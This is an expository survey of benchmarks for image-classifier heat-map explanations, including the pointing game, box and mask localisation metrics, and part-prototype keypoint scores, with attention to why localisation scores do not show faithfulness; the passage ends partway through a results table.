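Zhang and colleagues ran the game on the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007 (VOC07), using boxes, and on 40,137 COCO photographs, using outlines. They also reported results for a difficult subset, in which objects of the target class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. Each cell below gives the percentage for all images, then for the difficult subset. CNN-S and GoogleNet are image classifiers from that time.

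| Method | VOC07, CNN-S | VOC07, GoogleNet | COCO, GoogleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 / 42.6 | 69.5 / 42.6 | 27.7 / 19.4 |
| Gradient | 78.6 / 59.8 | 79.3 / 61.4 | 42.6 / 36.3 |
| Deconvolution | 73.1 / 45.9 | 74.3 / 49.4 | 35.7 / 27.9 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 68.1 / 41.3 | 72.8 / 50.2 | 40.2 / 32.7 |
| CAM | – | 80.8 / 61.9 | 41.6 / 35.0 |
| Excitation backprop | 73.7 / 52.9 | 79.3 / 60.4 | 43.6 / 37.1 |
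| Contrastive excitation backprop | 78.7 / 61.7 | 85.1 / 72.3 | 53.8 / 48.3 |

The first row is a baseline that ignores the network and points at the middle of every image. It reaches 69.5 per cent on VOC07 because many objects there are large and close to the middle. It drops to 27.7 per cent on COCO, where objects are smaller.

Deconvolution's 74.3 per cent is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, did worse than the centre point on VOC07 with CNN-S. But it beat the centre by almost five points on COCO with the same network, so the VOC07 result doesn't show that its maps were worthless.

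These rankings are now out of date, and even at the time they depended on the network. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) reran the game with VGG16, which Zhang and colleagues had also used, and with the newer ResNet50. On VOC07, contrastive excitation backprop narrowly beat Grad-CAM with ResNet50 (90.7 per cent to 90.4) but fell well behind it with VGG16 (79.9 to 86.6).

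A method can also beat the centre point with maps that barely depend on the class. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) compared each method's maps for the classes that VGG16 rated most and least likely. For plain excitation backprop, the two maps had a correlation close to 1, yet the method scored 77.5 per cent on VOC07 with VGG16, almost eight points above the centre. The contrastive version, whose maps changed with the class, scored 82.1. On the difficult subset, the gap between the two versions doubled, with the plain version scoring 57.8 and the contrastive version 67.0. The difficult images test selectiveness better, because on the others a map can do well just by finding whatever is prominent.

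Favouring the middle of the image also raises a method's score. One version of Sagemüller and Verdier's method tended to put its brightest point at the edge of the image. In a test on 100 images, it scored 52.4 per cent, while always choosing the centre scored 71.4. They then dimmed every map near its edges, and the method's score rose to 76.4. This was reasonable because a smoothing step was pushing the maximum outwards, but the dimming added 24 points without adding any information about the classifier.

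### Why a point and a box reward different maps

Zhang and colleagues also ran a box test, of a kind that has become a field of its own. They used about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, most with one dominant object. They turned each map into a box with a threshold tuned for each method. They then computed the intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box had to reach an IoU of 0.5 to count as correct. These are the results for four methods with GoogleNet:

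| Method | Pointing accuracy on VOC07 (high is good) | Box error on ImageNet (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive excitation backprop | **85.1** | 57.0 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 48.1 |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3 | **38.7** |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 41.6 |

Of the four, the contrastive version points most accurately but draws the least accurate boxes. It makes one map for "elephant" and another for "not elephant", then subtracts the second from the first. Evidence common to both cancels out, which usually leaves only the most distinctive part of the animal. If that part is the head and fills a fifth of the elephant's box, the brightest point scores a hit, but a box around the head has an IoU of only 0.2, which counts as an error.

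The plain version highlights more of the elephant, so its box fits better when the elephant is alone. When a zebra stands next to the elephant, the plain map for "elephant" also highlights the zebra, and its brightest point may land on the wrong animal.

The scoring rules may not fully explain the reversal, because the two tests used different photographs and Zhang and colleagues had retrained GoogleNet's output layer for VOC07. Neither test shows which version is more faithful. A contrastive map that highlights only an elephant's head loses marks on the box test even if the classifier uses only the head. The same map gets full marks in the pointing game even if the classifier uses the whole body and the map leaves out most of the evidence.

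### When a miss is the right answer

Zhang and colleagues show two typical failures. GoogleNet's map for skis was brightest on the ski poles, and its map for a sink was brightest on the faucet. They call this attention false and explain that faucets and sinks often appear together. But a classifier might learn to treat a faucet as evidence of a sink for the same reason. If GoogleNet did so, the map was faithful and the game counted it as a miss, as in the example of the train and the rails. Covering the poles and checking whether the score for "skis" falls would show whether GoogleNet relied on them.

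Elsewhere in the paper, they interpreted a similar map quite differently. Another classifier's map for "father" mostly highlighted the child, and they took this as a sign that the classifier may rely on a child being present to recognize a father. If the map's brightest point were on the child, the pointing game would count it as a miss.

Sagemüller and Verdier argue that misses may be the most insightful cases, because they can reveal a classifier using something unexpected, such as the background. They still expect a useful method to score about as well as its rivals, because high scores elsewhere suggest that these classifiers mostly rely on the objects. Their best version scored 84.3 per cent on VOC07 images, against 90.5 for Grad-CAM, and they suggest that the extra misses might reflect greater sensitivity to odd behaviour in the classifier. This could be true, but anyone with a low-scoring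 method could say the same, and the game cannot test it. Other critics of the game have therefore turned to synthetic images with a planted right answer.

### From selectiveness to explanation quality

Later papers calculated the score the same way but interpreted it more broadly. In 2019, Fong and colleagues described comparing maps with image annotations as a common way to evaluate attribution methods, which assign importance to parts of the input. *Abs-CAM* (2022) uses the game to measure the quality of a saliency map. In *G-CAME* (2023), which explains object detectors, a good explanation is expected to score high. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of such explanations, attributes the game's wide adoption to its "simplicity and reliability".

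The broader interpretation also requires evidence that the classifier uses the labelled object, which a pointing score cannot provide. Some researchers interpret the pointing game more cautiously. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) classifies it as a test of plausibility and notes that covering a different object sometimes changes the output more than covering the object of interest.

### Scoring the whole map

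A single pixel reveals little about the rest of a map, and several variants of the game try to fix this. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) cites an earlier finding that the original was too forgiving, and counts every point above a threshold as a hit or a miss. The most popular variant, the energy-based pointing game, comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*. It is the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the box:

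$$E = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in B} S_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} S_{ij}}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the value of the map at pixel $(i,j)$, and $B$ is the set of pixels inside the box. Wang and colleagues tested faithfulness separately from this score, by masking half of each image according to the map and measuring the change in the class score. Two years later, *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) used the energy score to assess a map's reliability, on the grounds that a dependable map should overlap with the object.

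Energy scores from different papers are hard to compare. For Score-CAM on ImageNet photographs, Wang and colleagues reported over 60 per cent, *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* reported 51.1, and *IS-CAM* (2020) reported 43.1 with VGG16. All six methods that *IS-CAM* compared on that network scored between 42.5 and 43.2. Differences in set-up thus changed Score-CAM's score by about 17 points, far more than the gap of less than one point between the six methods.

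The score also depends on the size of the object, because a map that is equally bright everywhere scores the box's share of the image. *Capturing Gaze Shifts for Guidance* (2025) corrects for this by dividing the energy score by that share, so a uniform map always scores 1. On a model that answers questions about images, maps of how attention shifts while the model processes a question scored 11.92 by this measure, and ordinary attention maps scored 5.40. The correction gives small objects the most influence on the average, because the best possible score is 2 for a box that covers half the image and 50 for one that covers a fiftieth.

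In *The Weighting Game*, Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022) compute the same share using a slightly widened outline of the object instead of a box. They show why this can improve on scoring a single point. In one pair of maps, the brightest point hit the target both times, but the share of brightness on the target was 61.6 per cent for a zebra and only 14.7 per cent for a person. In another pair, the brightest point narrowly missed a horse and a boat, although more than half of the brightness lay on them.

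They also scored six methods by both share of brightness and pointing on the same COCO photographs, which removes the doubt about the 2016 reversal. With ResNet50, guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals, came third by share of brightness (24.5 per cent) and last by pointing (25.9 per cent). Its third place is not reassuring, because Rebuffi and colleagues found that its maps were almost the same for the most and least likely classes, and they cite earlier evidence that randomising the network's weights changes the maps little.

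These variants deal with near misses and maps that spread over the whole image, but they still assume that the classifier uses only the object. If a classifier relies equally on a train and its rails, a faithful map scores 50 per cent, while a map that leaves out the rails scores 100 per cent.

### Do people work better with high-scoring maps?

Someone might defend the game on practical grounds, because heat maps are meant for people, who may find maps that highlight the object easier to use. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this with 320 lay participants in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Each participant saw photographs with the label and confidence score from a ResNet-34 classifier, and decided whether each label was correct. One group saw nothing else. Other groups also saw Grad-CAM maps, extremal perturbation maps (Fong and colleagues' method), or the three most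 similar training images of the predicted class. A further group saw maps from a salient-object detector, which highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier.

The table gives participants' mean accuracy in per cent. The photographs were a mix of ones the classifier had labelled correctly, ones it had labelled wrongly, and ones altered to fool it.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
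|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the differences among the three kinds of heat map were not statistically significant, although one kind did not depend on the classifier. On dog breeds, participants shown extremal perturbation maps did significantly worse than those shown no explanation.

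Nguyen and colleagues then took 150 correctly classified photographs from each dataset and checked whether participants did better when the map scored well. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, participants' accuracy correlated at 0.21 with pointing, 0.22 with IoU and 0.15 with success in a box test. The other correlations, for Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbation on both datasets, fell between −0.12 and 0.07. The highest correlation, 0.22, explains less than 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

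The correlations are weaker evidence against the scores than they first appear. The classifier was right about all 150 photographs, so participants could be right just by accepting its label, and the result can't show whether better maps help people catch mistakes. The study also guaranteed only two participants for each combination of photograph and explanation, so accuracy per photograph was noisy, which pulls correlations towards zero. Finally, these correlations compare photographs within one method, whereas benchmarks rank methods.

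Usefulness is also different from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights helped people despite misrepresenting the model. The study therefore does more to undermine the practical defence of the scores than to show that they fail to track faithfulness.

### Hits and overlap on chest X-rays

In medicine, the location of the evidence matters in itself. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), a study led by Adriel Saporta, Matthew Lungren and Pranav Rajpurkar, compared seven saliency methods on three types of network. Radiologists outlined ten conditions, such as lung lesions and fluid around the lungs. The study scored each map by hit rate, another name for the pointing game, and by the IoU between the map's highlighted region and the radiologists' outline. It also scored radiologists on the same task, which gives an upper reference point that the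 benchmarks on everyday photographs lack.

Grad-CAM generally located the conditions best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. For Grad-CAM, the gap was widest for conditions that were small or had complex shapes. Its maps also located a condition better when the model was more confident. This may be because the model relies more on the diseased area when it is confident, or because large, obvious abnormalities are easier both to diagnose and to hit.

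The meaning of a low score depends on what the doctor wants from the map. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* explains that heat maps could help physicians see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant spots. If a doctor wants the map to show where the disease is, a low score means that it failed to do so. But a doctor who wants to catch a model using irrelevant spots needs a map that highlights those spots, even though it will score low. The study acknowledges that poor localisation is hard to attribute, since the model may be at fault as well as the saliency method.

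Researchers have continued to use this benchmark. *MedicalPatchNet*, which presents a self-explainable patch-based classifier, reports hit rates on the same ten conditions, again alongside a radiologist benchmark.

### The game in 2026

The game is now used on newer kinds of model, and recent papers have found new problems with it, including how to score ties. Some methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, divide an image into patches and give every pixel in a patch the same value, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can share the maximum. Quantus, a widely used software toolkit, counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead drew one of the tied pixels at random, and most of these methods' advantage disappeared. Quantus's rule therefore introduces a method-dependent error, meaning one whose size differs between the methods compared. The same paper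 also averaged all maps over cells of 16 by 16 pixels to put them on equal terms. Two descendants of LRP then scored highest on a vision transformer, a newer kind of network. A decade earlier, LRP itself had scored lower than always pointing at the centre of the image.

*READ* (2026) applies the pointing game to video, with boxes around hands and objects in 300 clips. A method called MambaLRP scored highest on pointing and overlap, while the paper's own method, also called READ, scored highest on energy. The order was the same for all three model sizes tested, so repeating the comparison doesn't resolve the disagreement between the measures. If a paper reported only one of them, the choice of measure would determine which method ranked first.

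Other researchers use the game to judge models instead of explanations. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) trains classifiers to rely on regions that people have marked, then uses pointing scores to check that the explanation maps have moved to those regions. It repeats the check with other explanation methods because the training procedure already used one. It also warns that a pointing score alone does not establish what the model causally relies on.

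The pointing game makes little sense when the evidence has no outline. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) examines heat maps for classifiers that recognise AI-generated pictures. Because the evidence there is a statistical pattern in the texture, spread across the image, the paper limits its negative result about heat maps to this task. An annotator has no object to draw a box around when a model has generated the whole picture.

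## Weakly supervised localisation: object boxes as the test of a heat map

The box test that Zhang and colleagues ran alongside the pointing game comes from weakly supervised object localisation, a computer-vision task in which a model learns to find objects without being trained on hand-drawn boxes. The training labels are "weak" because they give each photograph's class but not the object's position.

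### From class label to box

A typical method trains a classifier on photographs labelled only with a class, such as "duck", and computes a heat map for that class, usually with CAM. It rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, applies a threshold and draws a box around the largest connected region above the threshold. The box counts as correct if its IoU with the annotated box is at least 0.5.

CAM often highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's face, so its boxes can be too small. Five well-known methods from 2017 to 2019 are meant to correct this by changing how the classifier is trained. Hide-and-seek hides random patches of the training images, so the classifier can't always rely on the face. ACoL and ADL erase the regions with the highest activations during training. SPG trains the network partly on rough foreground masks made from its own activations, and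 CutMix pastes patches of one image into another. All five still use CAM to compute the final map.

Reported top-1 localisation accuracy rose from 49.4 to 62.3 per cent on CUB and from 43.6 to 48.7 per cent on ImageNet. This metric counts a success only if the classifier also predicts the right class.

### Box scores as a measure of explanations

The box test works on any heat map, so researchers also used it to judge explanation methods. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) reported a localisation error of 36.9 per cent on ImageNet for its own method. A box in the centre of every image had an error of 46.3 per cent, and a box around the whole image 59.7 per cent. The paper also used a second metric, which crops the image to the box and runs the classifier on the crop:

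$$s(a,p) = \log(a) - \log(p)$$

Here $a$ is the box's share of the image, with a minimum of 0.05, and $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Lower scores are better, so the best box is small but still lets the classifier recognise the object. Annotated boxes scored 0.284, the paper's method 0.318 and the centre box 0.645. This is some evidence that the classifier, GoogLeNet, can recognise these objects without their surroundings. It doesn't show that GoogLeNet ignores the surroundings when they are present, or that it uses the whole object.

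Other papers relied on the annotated box more directly. *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations* (2021) used localisation accuracy on CUB as one of two measures of how interpretable saliency maps are. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) chose box metrics because boxes separate features likely to be relevant from the rest. A survey, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), listed localisation error among the definitions of faithfulness for images, but noted that this measure counts the entire object even if the classifier doesn't need many of its pixels. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) followed a classification of metrics that puts localisation and faithfulness in separate categories.

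### Why image labels leave the task ill-posed

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) argues that the task is ill-posed, meaning that image labels alone don't contain enough information to determine where the object is. The paper treats an image as a collection of patches that each show one cue, such as a duck's head or water. Image labels can at best teach a model how probable the class is given each cue. The method then has to separate object from background by applying a threshold to these probabilities.

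| Cue in the patch | Probability of the label "duck" given the cue | Part of the duck? |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.8 | Yes |
| Body | 0.7 | Yes |
| Water | 0.4 | No |
| Feet | 0.3 | Yes |
| Dirt | 0.1 | No |

Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, although every probability in the table is correct. Choe and colleagues prove that a perfect threshold exists only if

$$\frac{p(Y=1 \mid M^{\mathrm{fg}})}{p(Y=1 \mid M^{\mathrm{bg}})} \geq 1$$

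for essentially every pair of cues, where $Y=1$ means that the image has the class label, $M^{\mathrm{fg}}$ is a cue on the object and $M^{\mathrm{bg}}$ is a cue in the background. In other words, every part of the object must predict the class at least as well as anything in the background does.

Bayes' rule shows what determines this ratio for feet and water:

$$\frac{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{feet})}{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{water})} = \frac{p(\text{feet} \mid \text{duck})}{p(\text{water} \mid \text{duck})} \cdot \frac{p(\text{water})}{p(\text{feet})}$$

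Photographs of ducks usually show a lot of water and little of the feet, so the first fraction is small. Collecting more photographs of the same kind wouldn't change it. Choe and colleagues suggest adding photographs of ducks with visible feet, which raises the first fraction, or photographs of water without ducks, which raises the second.

They conclude that no weakly supervised method can label such images correctly, but their proof covers only methods that score each patch by the probability of the class. A method could also assume that objects are compact, or that feet are attached to bodies, but this knowledge would have to come from somewhere other than the image labels.

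A classifier that had learned the probabilities in the table would pose the same problem as the one that detects trains by their rails. A faithful heat map of this classifier would be brighter on the water than on the duck's feet, so no threshold could turn the map into the duck's outline.

### MaxBoxAcc and PxAP

Choe and colleagues also proposed two metrics that don't depend on a threshold chosen in advance. For $N$ images with annotated boxes $B^{(n)}$, the accuracy at map threshold $\tau$ and required overlap $\delta$ is

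$$\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{IoU}\left(\mathrm{box}(s^{(n)},\tau),\, B^{(n)}\right) \geq \delta\right]$$

where $s^{(n)}$ is the heat map and $\mathrm{box}(s^{(n)},\tau)$ is the box drawn from it. MaxBoxAcc is the highest value that any single $\tau$ achieves over the whole test set, with $\delta$ set at 0.5:

$$\mathrm{MaxBoxAcc}(\delta) = \max_{\tau}\, \mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta)$$

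PxAP is for datasets with full masks. At each threshold, pixel precision is the share of selected pixels that lie on the object, and pixel recall is the share of the object's pixels that the map selects. PxAP is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall:

$$\mathrm{PxAP} = \sum_{l} \mathrm{PxPrec}(\tau_l)\left(\mathrm{PxRec}(\tau_l) - \mathrm{PxRec}(\tau_{l-1})\right)$$

Both metrics use the map for the annotated class, so classifying the image correctly does not raise the score. Choe and colleagues later replaced MaxBoxAcc with a version that averages over required overlaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The new version also considers every box drawn from the map, not only the one around the largest piece.

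### How boxes helped methods that claimed not to use them

Earlier papers trained their classifiers without boxes, but many used localisation labels to choose settings. The hide-and-seek paper picked a threshold by looking at a few results, and the SPG paper searched over a grid of thresholds. Three of the five papers compared settings by their scores on the test set. Each new method also added settings to tune, such as how much of an image to hide. Some of the reported progress could therefore have come from tuning with boxes.

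Inconsistent thresholds added to the problem. In one photograph of a duck, the best threshold was 0.15 for CAM, 0.25 for hide-and-seek and 0.35 for ACoL. Training with erasure spreads the map over more of the bird, so a threshold of 0.2 can produce a larger box even when the map is no better at separating bird from background. At its own best threshold, ACoL's box had an IoU of 0.66, lower than CAM's 0.73.

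Better classification also raised top-1 scores. In a journal version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), hide-and-seek and ACoL averaged 2.8 and 2.3 points higher in classification accuracy than the plain CAM models, but their maps located objects less well.

### The methods under equal conditions

Choe and colleagues then gave every method the same separate validation images, with about 10 per class for ImageNet, 5 for CUB and 25 for OpenImages. The ImageNet and CUB images had boxes, and the OpenImages ones had full masks. For each combination of method, network and dataset, they tried 30 random settings and kept the one that located objects best on these images. This took about 9,000 GPU hours.

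As a few-shot baseline, they also trained a network directly on the validation images to mark the pixels inside the boxes or masks. The centre baseline produces the same map for every image, brightest in the middle. The table shows means over three networks, with the five later methods given as differences from CAM in percentage points. The metric is MaxBoxAcc for ImageNet and CUB, and PxAP for OpenImages.

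| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Overall | Overall, journal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Hide-and-seek | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Few-shot baseline | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 | 72.3 |
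| Centre baseline | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 | 50.5 |

No later method improved on CAM by more than 0.2 points overall, and the few-shot baseline beat them all. The validation labels were more useful for training a localiser than for tuning a weakly supervised one. They were also fairly quick to make. Extreme clicking takes 7 seconds per box, so an annotator could draw the 1,000 boxes for CUB in about two hours.

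The journal version corrected weaknesses in the first version, which had evaluated each model at the point in training where it localised best on the validation images. That point often came early and was partly due to chance. The supplement to *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* reports one CAM model that had a MaxBoxAcc of 71.1 on CUB but classified only 26.8 per cent of the birds correctly. The journal version used fully trained models and also reserved a fifth of the few-shot baseline's images for tuning. The baseline then lost to the best weakly supervised method in one of nine combinations of network and dataset. Both versions gave every method the same training budget, which may have been too small for some, and Choe and colleagues thought this explained why ADL scored below its published result on CUB.

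The finding applies to the methods of that period. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) tested newer ones, including SAT, a 2023 method built on a vision transformer. SAT reached a MaxBoxAcc of 92.1 on CUB and 70.1 on ImageNet, against 70.4 and 64.1 for CAM, but CAM ran on an older kind of network, which may account for some of the gain. Three of the earlier methods, hide-and-seek, ACoL and ADL, also beat CAM by 4 to 6 points on CUB using the same network as CAM, but on ImageNet all three were within about a point of it.

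### Choosing a model without human boxes

Murtaza and colleagues object that the 2020 protocol still uses human-drawn boxes twice, to select a model and to find the best threshold on the test set. Someone with only image labels can do neither, but could select the model with the best classification accuracy and set thresholds with Otsu's method, which divides each map's pixels into two groups that are as uniform as possible. Under these conditions, CAM's localisation accuracy on CUB fell from 70.4 to 29.4 per cent.

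Most of that loss came from thresholding. In their supplement, Murtaza and colleagues selected models by classification accuracy but kept the best threshold, and CAM still scored 67.0. Other methods depended much more on how the model was selected. SAT fell from 92.1 to 79.7, and F-CAM (2022) fell from 89.8 to 25.0. Localisation often peaks early in training and then declines while classification keeps improving, so the model with the highest classification accuracy may localise poorly.

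Their solution is to have software draw the validation boxes, which they tried in three ways. Selective Search needs no training and proposes boxes by merging similar neighbouring regions. A region proposal network (RPN) is trained on human-drawn boxes from other datasets to find objects of any kind. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, produces a heat map for the class name, and Otsu's method turns that heat map into a box.

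Selective Search and the RPN propose many boxes per image, so Murtaza and colleagues narrowed them down to one. They kept the top fifth by score, then only those containing the brightest point of a trained classifier's CAM map, and finally the box the classifier scored highest. The table shows how well the resulting boxes match human ones on CUB, and how accurate CAM is when each kind of box is used to select the model.

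| Boxes used for validation | Mean IoU with human boxes (%) | CAM accuracy, threshold from human test boxes | CAM accuracy, threshold from the validation boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 70.4 | 69.2 |
| RPN | 71.2 | 70.4 | 68.9 |
| CLIP | 68.8 | 69.8 | 68.0 |
| Selective Search | 40.0 | 61.2 | 22.8 |

Boxes from the RPN and CLIP did nearly as well as human boxes, though the RPN still depends on boxes people drew for other datasets. Both kinds also mostly preserved the ranking of methods. When either replaced human boxes for both selection and thresholds, 25 of the 28 pairs among the eight methods kept their order on CUB. With Selective Search boxes, NL-CCAM moved from last place to first.

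The kind of error seems to matter as well as the amount. In another experiment, Murtaza and colleagues randomly shifted, stretched and resized the human boxes, and CAM models selected with very noisy boxes still located objects well. Random errors partly cancel out over a thousand images. If Selective Search tends to make boxes too large or too small, its errors don't cancel, and the best threshold for matching its boxes is wrong for human ones.

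### Does a better box mean a more faithful map?

The box test can pass an unfaithful heat map and fail a faithful one. If a classifier recognises a bird species by its head alone, a map that highlights the whole bird passes, even though the classifier doesn't use the wings or tail. A faithful map, which highlights only the head, fails if its box fills less than half of the bird's box.

Choe and colleagues suspect that classifiers trained on CUB learn to look only at certain parts of birds, because every photograph in the dataset contains a bird. They propose adding photographs without birds. That could improve the boxes by changing what the classifier uses, but it wouldn't make a map of the original classifier any more accurate.

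The same problem affects comparisons between the weakly supervised methods. CAM and the five later methods all make their maps the same way and differ mainly in how they train the classifier. If hide-and-seek produces a wider map, its classifier may use more of the bird. The higher score would then reflect a different model rather than a better explanation method. The few-shot baseline is a more extreme case, because it scored 92.0 on CUB without using the classifier.

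The journal version also compared explanation methods on the same classifiers. On OpenImages, with a version of PxAP averaged over classes, CAM scored 60.5, integrated gradients 57.5, plain gradients 54.8 and guided backpropagation 54.2. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images ranging from a black image to the photograph. Guided backpropagation scored within a point of plain gradients, although Rebuffi and colleagues had found that its maps hardly change with the class. Choe and colleagues treated these scores as measures of localisation, but someone who took them as measures of faithfulness would have little reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation.

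The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) and *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) both warn against taking localisation scores as evidence of faithfulness. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) accepts that such scores mislead when a model relies on context, but still cites higher scores on mask-based metrics as evidence of better maps.

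In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise three kinds of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients. One version was also trained to make its Grad-CAM map move with the image when the image was flipped or cropped. They measured localisation by comparing the maps with radiologists' outlines of the tumours, and measured faithfulness separately with three direct tests.

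| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra goal |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest point on the tumour (high is good) | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of brightness on the tumour (high is good) | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Class probability as important pixels return (high is good) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Class probability as important pixels disappear (low is good) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of important regions (high is good) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

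Both localisation scores rose, which alone would have suggested a clear improvement, but of the three direct tests of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The differences on the direct tests were small compared with the variation between groups of patients, and the experiment used one dataset and one random seed, so faithfulness may still have changed.

The maps may be partly faithful despite their low scores, because earlier work had shown that information outside the tumour can predict its type in this dataset. For pituitary tumours, the ordinary network classified 94.9 per cent of images correctly, but the brightest point of its map lay on the tumour in only 7.1 per cent. Akter and colleagues say their results can't establish whether the network was using the surroundings.

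### Localisation as a goal in its own right

None of this counts against the box test when the goal is to locate objects, which Choe and colleagues state is the purpose of weakly supervised localisation. The annotated box is then the reference measurement rather than a proxy for one, and the few-shot baseline is a fair competitor because the task doesn't require an explanation.

The strongest practical case for learning without boxes comes from images that only experts can annotate. In their supplement, Murtaza and colleagues extended their protocol to microscope images of tissue, where non-experts struggle to identify the regions of interest. Someone labelling birds can avoid most of the difficulties of weak supervision by drawing boxes for two hours, but a hospital would need a pathologist to draw them.

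## Part prototypes scored with bird keypoints

The heat maps discussed so far explain networks that were not designed to be explained. In a part-prototype network, the explanation is part of the classification. The network compares patches of a new photograph with patches from its training photographs, so the explanation for the answer "blue jay" can be that the bird's head looks like a blue jay's head in a training photograph. Researchers check such explanations with the 15 keypoints per bird in CUB. Unlike an object box, each keypoint marks a specific part, so keypoints can help test whether a prototype matches the same part across photographs.

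### How ProtoPNet classifies a photograph

ProtoPNet, which dates from 2019, was the first of these networks and the model for most later ones. It usually has ten prototypes for each of CUB's 200 species. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a small grid, for example 7 by 7, in which each cell holds a vector (a list of numbers). Each prototype is a vector of the same length. ProtoPNet then takes three steps:

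1. It computes how similar each prototype is to each cell of the grid.
2. It keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype.
3. It computes a score for each species as a weighted sum of these values. A prototype normally raises the score of its own species and lowers the others.

The value that a prototype $p$ contributes for photograph $x$ is

$$g_p(x) = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

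where $z$ runs over the grid cells and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the most similar cell from a training photograph of the same species, which gives every prototype a picture.

To show where a prototype matched, the software enlarges its grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest few per cent of the values. The similarities determine the answer, so that part of the explanation is faithful by design. But the enlargement is not used in the classification, and as with CAM, the pixels under a high value may not be the ones that produced it. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) reports that in most networks used in earlier papers, every cell of the grid depends on every pixel. Even in VGG19, the most local of them,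 a cell depends on about 70 per cent of the pixels on average.

### The consistency and stability scores

Early papers supported their claims about prototypes with a few selected pictures. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) instead proposed two scores based on keypoints in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. For each prototype and photograph, they centre a 72-by-72-pixel box on the highest point of the enlarged map and record which keypoints fall inside. The result is a vector $o^p(x)$ whose entry for each part is 1 if the part is inside the box and 0 otherwise.

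The consistency score is the share of prototypes that keep matching the same part:

$$a^p = \frac{1}{|I_p|}\sum_{x \in I_p} o^p(x) \qquad S_{\mathrm{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{p} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_i a^p_i \geq \mu\right]$$

Here $I_p$ is the set of test photographs of the prototype's species, $M$ is the number of prototypes, and the threshold $\mu$ is 0.8. A species has about 30 test photographs, so a prototype passes if some part falls inside its box in about 24 of them.

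The stability score measures how often the vector stays exactly the same after random noise $\xi$, with a standard deviation of 0.2, is added to the photograph:

$$S_{\mathrm{sta}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{p} \frac{1}{|I_p|}\sum_{x \in I_p} \mathbf{1}\left[o^p(x) = o^p(x+\xi)\right]$$

The table gives results on CUB as percentages. The first three columns use ResNet34 as the backbone (the convolutional network that produces the grid), and the last column gives the range of consistency across five backbones. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, ProtoPool shares prototypes between species, and Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype move relative to one another. TesNet trains the prototypes of each species to differ from one another.

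| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy | Consistency, five backbones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1 | 10.0–21.5 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 15.1–31.6 |
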